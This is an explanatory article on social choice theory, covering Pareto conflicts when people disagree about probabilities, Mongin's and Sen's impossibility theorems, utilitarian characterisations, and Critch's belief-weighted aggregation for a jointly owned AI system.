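Pareto* can also conflict with impartiality. In an example from McCarthy and colleagues, nobody can rank two kinds of life, such as a life of artistic achievement and a life of comfort. In one outcome, Ann has the first and Bob the second. In the other, they swap. Neither Ann nor Bob can rank the two outcomes, so under Pareto* society must also leave them unranked. But the outcomes differ only in who has which life, so an impartial society should find them equally good.

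## What happens when people disagree about probabilities?

In the examples so far, Ann and Bob agreed about the chances. Harsanyi's theorem depends on this, because his lotteries come with stated probabilities that everyone accepts. But many political disagreements are about probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) observe in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them.

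Economists usually model such cases with a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In this framework, people choose among acts, each of which gives an outcome for every possible state of the world without stating how likely the states are. If Ann's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, we can infer from them both her utilities for outcomes and her subjective probabilities for events. She ranks acts by expected utility using her own probabilities, and Bob does the same with his.

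### A bet that both sides want

Suppose Ann thinks that an event has a probability of 0.9 and Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.1. They can make a bet in which Ann gains 1 unit of utility if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Bob's payoffs are the reverse. Their expected utilities are

Ann: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Bob: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8.

Both favour the bet, although their gains add up to zero whether or not the event happens. If society weights their utilities equally, the bet has a social utility of 0 whatever the probabilities, which is no better than not betting. Yet the ex ante Pareto principle requires society to rank the bet higher.

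In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity, because people express the same preference but have incompatible reasons for it. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If each thinks his chance is 90%, each expects a utility of 0.4 from fighting. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and if they had similar beliefs there would be no duel.

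Mongin argues that the fact that everyone prefers an option does not by itself justify choosing it. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for him, so satisfying everyone's preferences need not make everyone better off. Citizens may all want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. Mongin concludes that an observer who ranks options for society needs reasons, and should draw them from people's reasons for their preferences as well as from the preferences themselves. In the bet, Ann's reason is that the event is likely and Bob's is that it is unlikely. An observer who accepts either person's reason must expect the other to lose 0.8.

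This doesn't mean society should forbid the bet. Gilboa and colleagues say they are arguing only against society using the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not against the duel taking place. Someone who values personal freedom can let Ann and Bob bet without believing the bet makes society better off.

### Why society can't average both beliefs and utilities

An obvious compromise is to average Ann's and Bob's probabilities and also average their utilities. To see what goes wrong, let E_A[u_B] be Bob's expected utility calculated with Ann's probabilities, and similarly for the other combinations. The expected social utility of any act is then

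¼(E_A[u_A] + E_B[u_B] + E_A[u_B] + E_B[u_A]).

For the bet, this is ¼(0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8) = 0. The first two terms are Ann's and Bob's own expected utilities. Each of the last two combines one person's beliefs with the other's utilities and represents nobody's preferences. Together, the last two can outweigh the first two even when Ann and Bob agree on what to do.

Changing the weights doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose society gives Ann's utility a positive weight a and Bob's a positive weight b. We can change the stakes so that Ann wins or loses 1/a and Bob wins or loses 1/b. The weighted gains and losses still cancel out, so the bet has no value to society, whatever probability society uses. But Ann expects to gain 0.8/a and Bob expects to gain 0.8/b, so both still want it.

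To respect all such agreements, society must therefore give one person, say Bob, no weight and adopt Ann's probabilities, which makes Ann a dictator. If society instead gave the event a probability of 0.5, it would reject an act that gives Ann 1 if the event happens and −2 otherwise, because the expected utility would be −0.5. Ann expects 0.7 from this act, so if it also gives Bob a small certain gain, both of them want something that society rejects. Strong Pareto rules out even Ann's dictatorship, because it requires society to follow Bob's preference whenever Ann is indifferent.

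Two theorems show how general the problem is. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider procedures that meet the following conditions:

- The group maximises expected utility.
- The group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs, and its values only on individual values.
- If everyone has the same beliefs, the group has them too.
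- The group's choices are Pareto optimal, judged by each person's own expected utility.

They prove that the procedure for combining beliefs must be dictatorial, so that the group always takes its probabilities from the same person.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) needs only a single profile. It assumes that individuals and society all satisfy Savage's axioms, but not that society combines beliefs and values separately. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, the only solutions are dictatorial, and under strong Pareto there are none. In an earlier version of the paper, Mongin (1993) explained that the main restriction is affine independence, meaning that nobody's probabilities (or nobody's utilities) are a weighted combination of the others'. The result for strong Pareto also requires some minimal agreement among individuals, and it has exceptions when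 everyone has the same probabilities or the same utilities. For example, if Ann and Bob have the same utilities, society can average their probabilities, because an act that is better by both their estimates is also better by the average.

Affine independence matters because, without it, society can sometimes average both beliefs and utilities and still satisfy the Pareto principle. Suppose Carol has Ann's beliefs and Bob's utilities, while Dan has Bob's beliefs and Ann's utilities. The four terms in the formula above are then the expected utilities of four actual people, and society's expected utility is the average of theirs. The Pareto principle no longer requires society to favor the bet, because Carol and Dan each expect to lose 0.8 from it. But we can't count on a society to contain such people.

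The impossibility also affects panels of experts. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin imagines an insurer who asks a panel to rank possible versions of a new policy and then combines the rankings into one. If the insurer respects every unanimous preference and wants to maximise expected utility, the same results apply. The statistician Howard Raiffa had discussed a similar case in 1968, in which all the experts prefer one option but their average probabilities and average utilities favour another. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Raiffa thought the averages were right.

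Mongin tried to keep both requirements by letting the utility of an outcome depend on the state of the world, as the value of money may depend on whether one is alive to spend it. If utilities can vary freely between states, the paradox disappears. However, we can then no longer infer anyone's probabilities from their preferences, because a person who strongly prefers to be paid in some state may either think that state likely or value money more in it. When Mongin added enough structure to identify the probabilities again, versions of the impossibility returned under stronger assumptions.

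### Applying Pareto only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues keep expected utility and restrict the Pareto principle instead. They call an act a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of every event that affects its outcome. Under their restricted Pareto condition, society must be indifferent between two lotteries if every individual is. The condition doesn't apply to Ann and Bob's bet, because they disagree about the event's probability.

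They prove that the condition holds if and only if society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probability for each event is a weighted sum of individual probabilities, where the probability weights add up to one. The two sets of weights can differ, so society could trust Ann's forecasts more than Bob's while counting their interests equally. As in Harsanyi's theorem, some weights may be zero or negative unless we add stronger conditions.

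The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem applied to lotteries with agreed probabilities. The result for probabilities is more surprising, because the condition places no direct requirement on events whose probabilities people disagree about. The proof assumes that events are finely divisible, so people can find an event with any given probability.

First, suppose everyone gives some event a probability of ½. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of ½.

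Suppose that events E and F each have a probability of 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob, but that society gives E a probability of 0.4 and F a probability of 0.6. Because events are finely divisible, there is a third event whose probability, for Ann, Bob and society alike, is halfway between the probability of E and the probability that F does not happen. That is 0.5 for both Ann and Bob but 0.4 for society, which contradicts the first step. Society's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the individuals' probabilities for it. As with utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, society's probability must also change at a constant rate as the individual probabilities move along a straight line, so it is a weighted sum of them.

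Restricting Pareto in this way doesn't remove every kind of spurious agreement, since people may agree on a probability only because each lacks some information. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), restricted Pareto can then force society to follow a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they know. For example, suppose the state is red, green or blue, and all three were equally likely at first. Ann has learned that it isn't blue, and Bob has learned that it isn't green. Both now give red a probability of ½, so both are indifferent to an act that gives each of them 1 if the state is red and −1 otherwise. Restricted Pareto requires society to be indifferent as well, even though Ann's and Bob's information together shows that the state is red.

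Averaging probabilities can also make society's belief depend on whether it averages before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob receive evidence that both consider twice as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, this doubles the odds each assigns to the event. Ann's odds rise from 9:1 to 18:1 and her probability to about 0.95, while Bob's odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9 and his probability to about 0.18. The average is now 0.56. But if society starts from the earlier average of 0.5 and updates that, it gets 0.67.

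Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can both maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule if it combines utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically. With equal weights, the group multiplies Ann's and Bob's probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one. In the last example, this gives 0.5 before the evidence and 0.67 after it, whether Ann and Bob update before or after the group combines their probabilities. In the example with three colours, it makes red certain, because each of the other states has a probability of 0 for at least one of them. Dietrich proves that only these linear-geometric rules work if we also require continuity and a minimal version of Pareto.

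Under the geometric rule, society can contradict beliefs that everyone shares. Suppose there are four states, to which Ann gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, and Bob gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.25. Both think there is a 50% chance that one of the first two states will occur, but the geometric rule makes that chance 44%. Whether this is a mistake depends on why Ann and Bob agree. If they have separate evidence about the individual states, their agreement about the total may be a coincidence.

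Restricted Pareto also doesn't apply in many cases where agreement seems genuine. Suppose a project gives Ann and Bob 1 each if an event happens and −1 each if it doesn't. Ann gives the event a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.6, so both want the project, but the condition doesn't apply because their probabilities differ. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose instead that society should follow a unanimous preference if a single set of beliefs would justify it for everyone. The project passes because a probability of 0.7 would justify it for both Ann and Bob. The original bet fails because Ann needs a probability above ½ and Bob needs one below ½. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler still defend trade based on different tastes, because tastes, unlike beliefs, can't be wrong.

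Society could also use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), every probability in the set is a weighted average of individuals' probabilities. A 2025 paper by Kurata and Nakamura studies their Pareto* principle under ambiguity, where people may not have precise probabilities.

### Weights that follow the evidence

The mathematician Andrew Critch considers parties who must agree to a contract, rather than Mongin's observer who judges what is good for society. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations that could build a powerful AI system together, but may build competing systems if neither finds the terms attractive enough. He looks for policies for the joint system that are Pareto-optimal when each party judges gains and losses by its own beliefs.

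In his main example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see it as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see it as green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy.

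A robot that maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, with fixed weights that add up to one, can't do as well for both of them. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. Critch shows that breaking ties at the boundaries doesn't solve the problem either.

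A Pareto-optimal policy instead multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the system has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, their weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the robot sees green, giving Bob the whole cake scores 27 and giving it all to Alice scores 3.

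Critch proves that this holds for any finite sequence of observations and actions. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some initial weights, it evaluates each party's utility with that party's own beliefs and adjusts the weights in this way. If Alice assigns twice the probability that Bob does to each of ten successive observations, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1,024. If the parties share the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

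The calculation looks like Bayesian updating. The policy acts as if a hidden coin toss had decided both whose beliefs are correct and whose utilities matter, and the observations gradually reveal the result. The policy avoids the impossibility theorems because it doesn't combine one set of probabilities with one fixed utility function of outcomes. Instead, the weight on Alice's utility depends on what happens. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to a bet about the year Michael Jackson was born. The answer may not matter to any decision either person makes, but the arbitrator needs it to know whom to pay.

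The cake example is also a case of spurious unanimity. Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 40, while giving it all to one of them gives 30. An observer who weights them equally therefore knows that the agreed policy will produce a worse result than splitting the cake, whichever colour the robot sees. Critch's theorem shows what the parties have to accept if they want to take every opportunity for a deal that each expects to gain from, but it doesn't answer Mongin's objection to the Pareto principle. The parties also have to commit to the policy in advance, because Bob will want to change it once the robot has seen red and he is about to get nothing.

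The theorem doesn't determine the initial weights. A policy that serves only one party is Pareto optimal, but the other would never agree to it. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and continue to disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has made observations that she hasn't, she should learn from his beliefs instead of betting against them, and she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. In practice, the system would also have to find out the parties' beliefs, which they may have reason to misreport, for instance by exaggerating how much the system's decisions will affect them.

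## Do cardinal utilities by themselves escape Arrow's theorem?

Cardinal utilities do not escape Arrow's theorem by themselves. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains without interpersonal comparisons, however precisely we measure each person's utility. Arrow's procedures receive only rankings, which omit how strongly people prefer one option to another. According to *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), it is common knowledge that this omission is to blame for the paradox, and society could solve it by taking cardinal utility into account. But cardinal utility in the article's sense "subsumes some sort of interpersonal comparison", which VNM utilities do not include.

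### Sen's framework

In Sen's framework, a profile is a list of utility functions, one for each person, and a procedure turns every profile into a social ranking. Arrow's conditions carry over with small changes. Independence of irrelevant alternatives now requires that if everyone's utilities for x and y are the same in two profiles, the social ranking of x and y is also the same. This condition alone excludes much less than Arrow's version. Ranking options by total utility satisfies it, because we can compare the totals for x and y without knowing anyone's utility for a third option.

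We also have to decide what the numbers mean. If Bob's utility for y rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and all his other utilities double as well, this may be just a change of unit. Sen expressed each view about what the numbers mean as an invariance condition, which specifies which changes to a profile carry no information and requires the social ranking to stay the same when we make them. If utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people, the ranking must stay the same even when we apply a different positive affine transformation, aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, to each person's utility function uᵢ.

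Suppose Ann has a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y, while Bob has 0 for x and 0.6 for y. The sum is 1 for x and 0.6 for y, so it ranks x higher. If we double Bob's utilities, his utility for y becomes 1.2 and the sum ranks y higher. Nobody's preferences have changed, so the sum violates the invariance condition.

### The proof

A cleverer formula won't help, because two numbers on a scale without a fixed zero and unit show only which of them is larger. Suppose Ann's utilities for x and y are 1 and 0 in one profile, and 0.9 and 0.2 in another. If we multiply the first pair by 0.7 and add 0.2, we get the second pair. In general, if her utilities are p and q in the first profile and p′ and q′ in the second, we can use

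a = (p′ − q′)/(p − q) and b = p′ − ap.

If Ann ranks x and y in the same order in both profiles, the two differences have the same sign, so a is positive. If she is indifferent in both, we only need to add a constant.

Take any two profiles, U and V, in which each person ranks x and y the same way. We can transform each person's utilities in U, choosing a and b separately for each, to get a new profile U′ in which everyone's utilities for x and y match those in V. Society has the same ranking in U and U′ by the invariance condition, and it ranks x and y the same way in U′ and V by independence. So it ranks x and y the same way in U and V.

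The social ranking of x and y therefore depends only on how each person ranks those two options, which is Arrow's original independence condition. This holds for every pair, so the procedure uses only people's rankings from the profile. Arrow's theorem then applies, so with more than two options, no procedure can satisfy all his conditions.

The profile contains information about strength of preference, but independence prevents us from using it. Whether a strawberry has a utility of 0.9 or 0.1 for Ann depends on which gambles between a banana and a coconut she would accept in its place. Under independence, society can't consider coconuts when it ranks bananas against strawberries, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

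Sen's theorem assumes that a procedure must handle every assignment of numbers to options. VNM utilities rule out some assignments, since the utility of a fair coin toss between two outcomes must be halfway between the utilities of those outcomes. Mongin proved that even with fewer profiles to handle, any procedure that satisfies independence, strong Pareto and Sen's invariance condition has a dictator if the options are lotteries over at least three outcomes.

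His proof instead starts by deriving nonnegative weights such that an option with a higher weighted sum of utilities is always socially better. If Ann and Bob both had positive weights, we could find two options that they rank in opposite ways and reverse the social ranking by changing the unit of Ann's utility. So only one person can have a positive weight, and the others can at most break ties when that person is indifferent.

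### Does a weaker independence condition help?

Since a pair of options carries no cardinal information, we might apply independence only to larger sets. With three options, we can see where each person's middle option lies between the other two. Suppose we require only that the social ranking of x, y and z be determined by individual preferences among lotteries over those three options. The social ranking of x and y may then depend on preferences involving z.

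If x, y and z are the only options, this condition excludes nothing. We could set each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 and add up the results. But if there is a fourth option, w, the old condition still holds. Suppose each person's ranking of x and y is the same in two profiles. We can rescale utilities so that each person's numbers for x and y are also the same in both. A third profile can then combine those numbers with the numbers for z from the first profile and for w from the second. Society ranks x and y the same way in the first and third profiles, because they agree about x, y and z. It also ranks them the same way in the second and third, because those agree about x, y and w. Society therefore ranks x and y the same way in the first and second profiles, even if people's utilities for z and w differ between them.

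The argument extends to any set of options that leaves out at least one, because we can change people's utilities for one outside option at a time. To use cardinal information, a procedure must be able to take into account people's utilities for all the options at once.

Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's theorem would survive if both individuals and society expressed their preferences by VNM utility functions. The argument above concerns only the order in which society ranks the options, but Samuelson's formulation also requires a cardinal scale for society. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved that the conjecture is true if the procedure must also satisfy a continuity axiom, and false without it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, cite this article, Hylland's 1980 comment of the same title,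 Sen's book and later work for the conclusion that restricting people to VNM preferences is not enough to escape the impossibility.

### What comparisons between people make possible

With Sen's framework, we can also ask which comparisons between people's utilities would be enough to escape Arrow's theorem. A procedure has to ignore meaningless changes to the utility numbers, and the more we can compare, the fewer of these changes there are.

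| What we can compare | Changes that carry no information | A rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | the same increasing transformation of everyone's utilities | maximin |
| Units | a common multiplier, with a separate constant for each person | the utilitarian sum |
| Zeros | a separate increasing transformation for each person that keeps 0 at 0 | a head-count rule |
| Levels and units | a common multiplier and a common constant | maximin or the sum |
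| Levels, units and zeros | a common multiplier | a sum of square roots |

Suppose x gives Ann 9 and Bob 2, while y gives Ann 5 and Bob 4. Maximin ranks y above x, because the lowest level is 4 in y and 2 in x. If we apply the same increasing transformation to all four numbers, such as squaring them, the same person stays worst off in each option and maximin still ranks y above x. But if we add 10 to Bob's utilities alone, x gives 9 and 12, y gives 5 and 14, and the ranking reverses, so maximin requires utility levels that are comparable between people.

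Option x has the higher total, 11 to 9, and adding 10 to Bob's utilities makes this 21 to 19. Adding a different constant to each person's utilities never changes the ranking, because both totals change by the same amount. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either, but squaring them can. For example, if the two people's utilities are 9 and 2 for one option and 8 and 4 for another, the second option has the higher total, 12 to 11. After squaring, the first has the higher total, 85 to 80.

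A head-count rule ranks options by how many people fall below zero, which might mark a poverty line, and uses one fixed person's preferences to break ties. It needs neither levels nor units. The tie-breaker isn't a dictator, because his preferred option ranks lower if it leaves more people below the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice theory calls such rules less compelling than maximin or the sum, but they satisfy all of Arrow's conditions in Sen's form. The sum of square roots needs the most information. As we saw earlier, adding 7 to everyone's welfare can reverse its ranking, so it makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero.

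Arrow's impossibility still holds when utilities are cardinal but cannot be compared between people. Interpersonal comparisons are enough to remove it, even without cardinal utilities. Maximin and the head-count rule, for example, do not use cardinal utilities.

For another example, suppose voters grade each option from A to E, and society ranks options by their median grades. An option with grades A, B, B, E and E has a median of B. Finding the median doesn't require the step from A to B to be as large as the step from B to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem shows that, with an odd number of voters, this method satisfies Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting.

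The method works only if a B from Ann means the same as a B from Bob. The mathematician Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a version of it, insist that voters share a common language of grades. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, a profile of grades contains no more information than a profile of rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility returns.

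### When is the sum the only possible rule?

Comparable units allow society to add utilities, but they do not force it to. Society could still follow Ann's preferences and consult Bob's only when Ann is indifferent. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers found in 1977 which further conditions exclude everything except the sum. A procedure ranks options by total utility if and only if it satisfies:

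- Unrestricted domain: it handles every profile of utility functions.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, in Sen's form.
- Strong Pareto.
- Anonymity: swapping people's utility functions doesn't change the social ranking.
- Comparable units: the social ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each person's.

As in Arrow's theorem, there must be more than two options.

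We can prove this in two steps. The first is to show that society's ranking of two options can depend only on the list of utilities that each gives people. Suppose x and y give the lists p and q in one profile, while z and w give the same two lists in another. We can construct a third profile in which x and z both give p, while y and w both give q. Everyone there is indifferent between x and z and between y and w. By strong Pareto, society is too, so it must rank x against y the same way as z against w. By independence, it ranks x against y as it does in the first profile, and z against w as it does in the second. The names of the options and the rest of the profile therefore make no difference, a property that social choice theorists call welfarism. The argument needs an extra step if the two pairs have an option in common.

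The second step shows that lists with the same total are equally good. If we subtract 3 from Ann's utilities and 2 from Bob's, the lists (5, 2) and (3, 4) become (2, 0) and (0, 2). These differ only in who gets what, so by anonymity they are equally good. Since the constants carry no information, (5, 2) and (3, 4) are equally good too. The same reasoning applies to any transfer of utility between two people, and with enough transfers we can turn any list into any other with the same total. By strong Pareto, (5, 3) is better than (5, 2), so it is also better than (3, 4), and in the same way any list is better than one with a lower total.

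Without anonymity, the remaining conditions still imply that society ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, except that it may break ties in some other way. For example, society could follow Ann's preferences and use Bob's only when Ann is indifferent, which gives Ann a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0. Mongin points out that adding a continuity condition excludes this rule. Options with equal weighted sums then rank equally, and everyone has a positive weight, though the weights can differ.

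If levels are comparable as well as units, society has more rules to choose from. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that a rule satisfying strong Pareto, anonymity, independence and two further conditions must either be leximin or rank options by total utility whenever the totals differ. One further condition is that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking. The other is that someone who will be best off whatever happens doesn't always get their way.

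### Why doesn't Harsanyi's theorem contradict Sen's?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require anyone to be able to compare different people's VNM utilities, and a society that gives positive weight to both Ann and Bob can satisfy all of the theorem's premises. This looks like the non-dictatorial procedure that Sen proved impossible.

The two results are consistent because Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile. When we doubled Bob's utilities, the option with the larger unweighted sum changed from x to y. In Harsanyi's formula, doubling Bob's utilities also halves his weight. The value of y is then 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, still less than 1, so society still prefers x. The formula satisfies the invariance condition because the weights change with the scales.

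The weights may also change when people's preferences do. Suppose Bob changes his mind about a third option, z. Society can then give him twice as much weight and rank y above x, even though nobody has changed their mind about x or y. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Harsanyi's premises allow it because none of them relates society's ranking in one profile to its ranking in another, as independence does.

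Samuelson defended Bergson's social welfare function against Arrow in the same way. He said it needs only one profile, which could be any profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that Arrow's theorem doesn't limit this approach. Arrow's unrestricted domain condition doesn't apply if society considers only one profile, and his independence condition doesn't apply if society considers each profile separately.

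In 1976, Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng tried to close this gap by proving versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, which says that if everyone ranks x against y as they rank z against w, society must do the same. But this condition excludes strength of preference from the start. Suppose Ann gains 0.9 units of utility and Bob loses 0.1 if society chooses x over y, while Ann gains 0.1 and Bob loses 0.9 if it chooses z over w. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks x above y but w above z. Neutrality forbids this because Ann prefers x to y and z to w, while Bob has the opposite preferences in both cases. If each person simply prefers to have more, neutrality also requires society to treat a transfer from rich to poor like one from poor to rich. Samuelson ridiculed the condition with an example about redistributing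 chocolate.

### Mongin's theorem for many profiles

If the weights can change from profile to profile, Harsanyi's formula isn't utilitarian in the usual sense, because classical utilitarians count everyone equally, whatever their preferences. Sen complained in 1986 that an axiomatic argument for utilitarianism should determine the weights independently of the utility functions that society combines.

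Mongin answered this objection by proving a version of Harsanyi's theorem for many profiles. He considered procedures that rank lotteries over at least three outcomes for every profile of VNM utility functions. In each profile, the social ranking must satisfy the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Across profiles, the procedure must satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives in Sen's form. Mongin proved that the same list of weights then works for every profile. Strong Pareto makes all the weights positive, and adding anonymity makes them equal.

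The weights are also unique, apart from a common factor. In the shared-bowl example, we couldn't determine Carol's weight because her utility was a combination of Ann's and Bob's. Here the same weights also have to work in profiles where her utility isn't such a combination, and those profiles determine her weight.

But with fixed weights, the social ranking again depends on the units in which utilities are measured. If Bob's weight is the same in every profile, doubling all his utilities can reverse the ranking. Mongin's procedures therefore violate the invariance condition for utilities that can't be compared between people, which is how they avoid Sen's impossibility. They rank alternatives as if utility units were comparable, although none of the premises involves such comparisons.

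The comparisons come in through the independence axiom for social preferences. By welfarism, society ranks lists of utilities. If p, q and r are such lists, and λ is a probability above zero, the axiom requires that p be at least as good as q if and only if

λp + (1 − λ)r is at least as good as λq + (1 − λ)r.

To get from p to the first mixture, or from q to the second, we multiply everyone's utility by the same number, λ, and add a separate constant, (1 − λ)rᵢ, to each person's. These are exactly the changes that leave the information in the utilities unchanged when units are comparable. Mongin proves that, given welfarism, the independence axiom and the invariance condition for comparable units are equivalent.

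D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, keep everyone's preferences fixed and vary only the VNM utility functions that represent them. In place of Pareto indifference, they assume that if two options give the same lists of utilities as two others, society ranks both pairs the same way, even if the utility scales differ between the pairs. They also assume that people's utilities can vary independently enough. If strong Pareto and anonymity also hold, society must again rank options by the unweighted sum of utilities.

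In our example, such a society prefers x when we write Bob's utility for y as 0.6 but prefers y when we write it as 1.2, even though Ann and Bob have the same preferences among lotteries in both cases. This makes sense only if the numbers contain information that the preferences don't, such as how much Bob's gain matters compared with Ann's. D'Aspremont and Mongin conclude that, as an ethical argument, Harsanyi's theorem in this form is no better and no worse than other characterisations of utilitarianism, including d'Aspremont and Gevers's.

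Broome thought completeness contained the assumption that people's utilities can be compared, but Mongin thinks this assumption also depends on transitivity and on the procedure receiving utility functions instead of preferences. He sees the theorem as most useful for ruling out combinations of views. Someone who accepts independence, strong Pareto and the VNM axioms for both individuals and society can't also use maximin to assess the distribution of income, or refuse to compare utilities at all.

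### Allowing context to matter

We can instead keep utilities incomparable and give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow defended the condition in 1963 on the grounds that we can observe people's preferences among the options available to society, but not among other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't justify the whole condition. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were as observable as their opinions of Al Gore and George W. Bush, because all three were candidates. Yet independence forbids using opinions of Nader to rank Gore against Bush.

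In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) goes further and calls the condition an unfortunate idea. He blames its adoption on an unreflective use of logical positivism, a philosophical movement that tied the meaning of claims to observation. Peitler and Schlag retell his example of five children in a kindergarten. Four of them prefer x to y and the fifth prefers y to x, so x seems better. We then learn that each of the four gets 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. Almost everyone who learns this prefers y, although no child's ranking has changed.

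To express this in terms of VNM preferences, Peitler and Schlag add four more options. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. For each of these four children, the difference between x and y is tiny on a scale from their own death to getting 1,001 toys. The extra options provide context even if nobody can choose them.

Peitler and Schlag distinguish two conditions in Arrow's theory. They call the options that society can currently choose the menu.

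- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of the menu doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about options outside it.
- Menu independence: removing an option from the menu doesn't change the social ranking of the others.

Sen objects to menu independence with the example of a polite guest, who may decline the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. Which options are feasible can also affect what we consider fair.

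They prove that no procedure can satisfy both conditions, strong Pareto and anonymity while always producing a social ranking that obeys the VNM axioms. They then weaken one condition at a time, as little as they can. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between that option and some lottery over the set, which may differ from person to person. For example, a strawberry is comparable to a banana and a coconut if everyone ranks it between the two.

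If we weaken menu independence to cover only the removal of comparable options, and keep the other conditions, exactly one procedure satisfies them all. It sets each person's utility to 0 for her worst option on the menu and 1 for her best, then adds up the utilities. If we instead weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that society must ignore preferences about outside options only when those options are comparable, there is again exactly one procedure. It assigns 0 and 1 to each person's worst and best of all possible options, whether or not they are on the menu. A person who is indifferent between all the relevant options gets 0 for each of them. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, and with fewer than 2n + 1, other procedures also satisfy the conditions.

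Harsanyi's theorem provides the weighted sum, and the remaining axioms make the weights equal. With two people, suppose the menu includes one option that is best for Ann and worst for Bob, and another that is the reverse. On the 0 to 1 scales, these options have utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1). Peitler and Schlag use anonymity and the condition about comparable options to show that society must be indifferent between them, so the weights must be equal. If the menu has no such options, we can add them and then remove them without affecting the ranking, because they are comparable to the rest of the menu.

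Only the second procedure solves Pearce's problem as he posed it. Suppose each child's utility is 1 for 1,001 toys, 0.999 for 1,000 toys and 0 for death, and that the fifth child would also get 1,000 toys under y. The second procedure, which uses all possible options as context, gives x a score of 4 and y a score of 4.995, so it chooses y. But if the menu contains only x and y, the first procedure gives each of the first four children 1 for x and 0 for y, and the fifth child the reverse. It therefore chooses x, under which the fifth child dies, by 4 to 1.

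Peitler and Schlag apply the second procedure to a monopolist that sells to students and adults. If it is allowed to charge them different prices, it charges students $20 and adults $35. Otherwise it charges everyone $30. Economists usually measure the benefit to buyers by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

| | Separate prices | One price |
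|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' utility (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' utility (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.33 |

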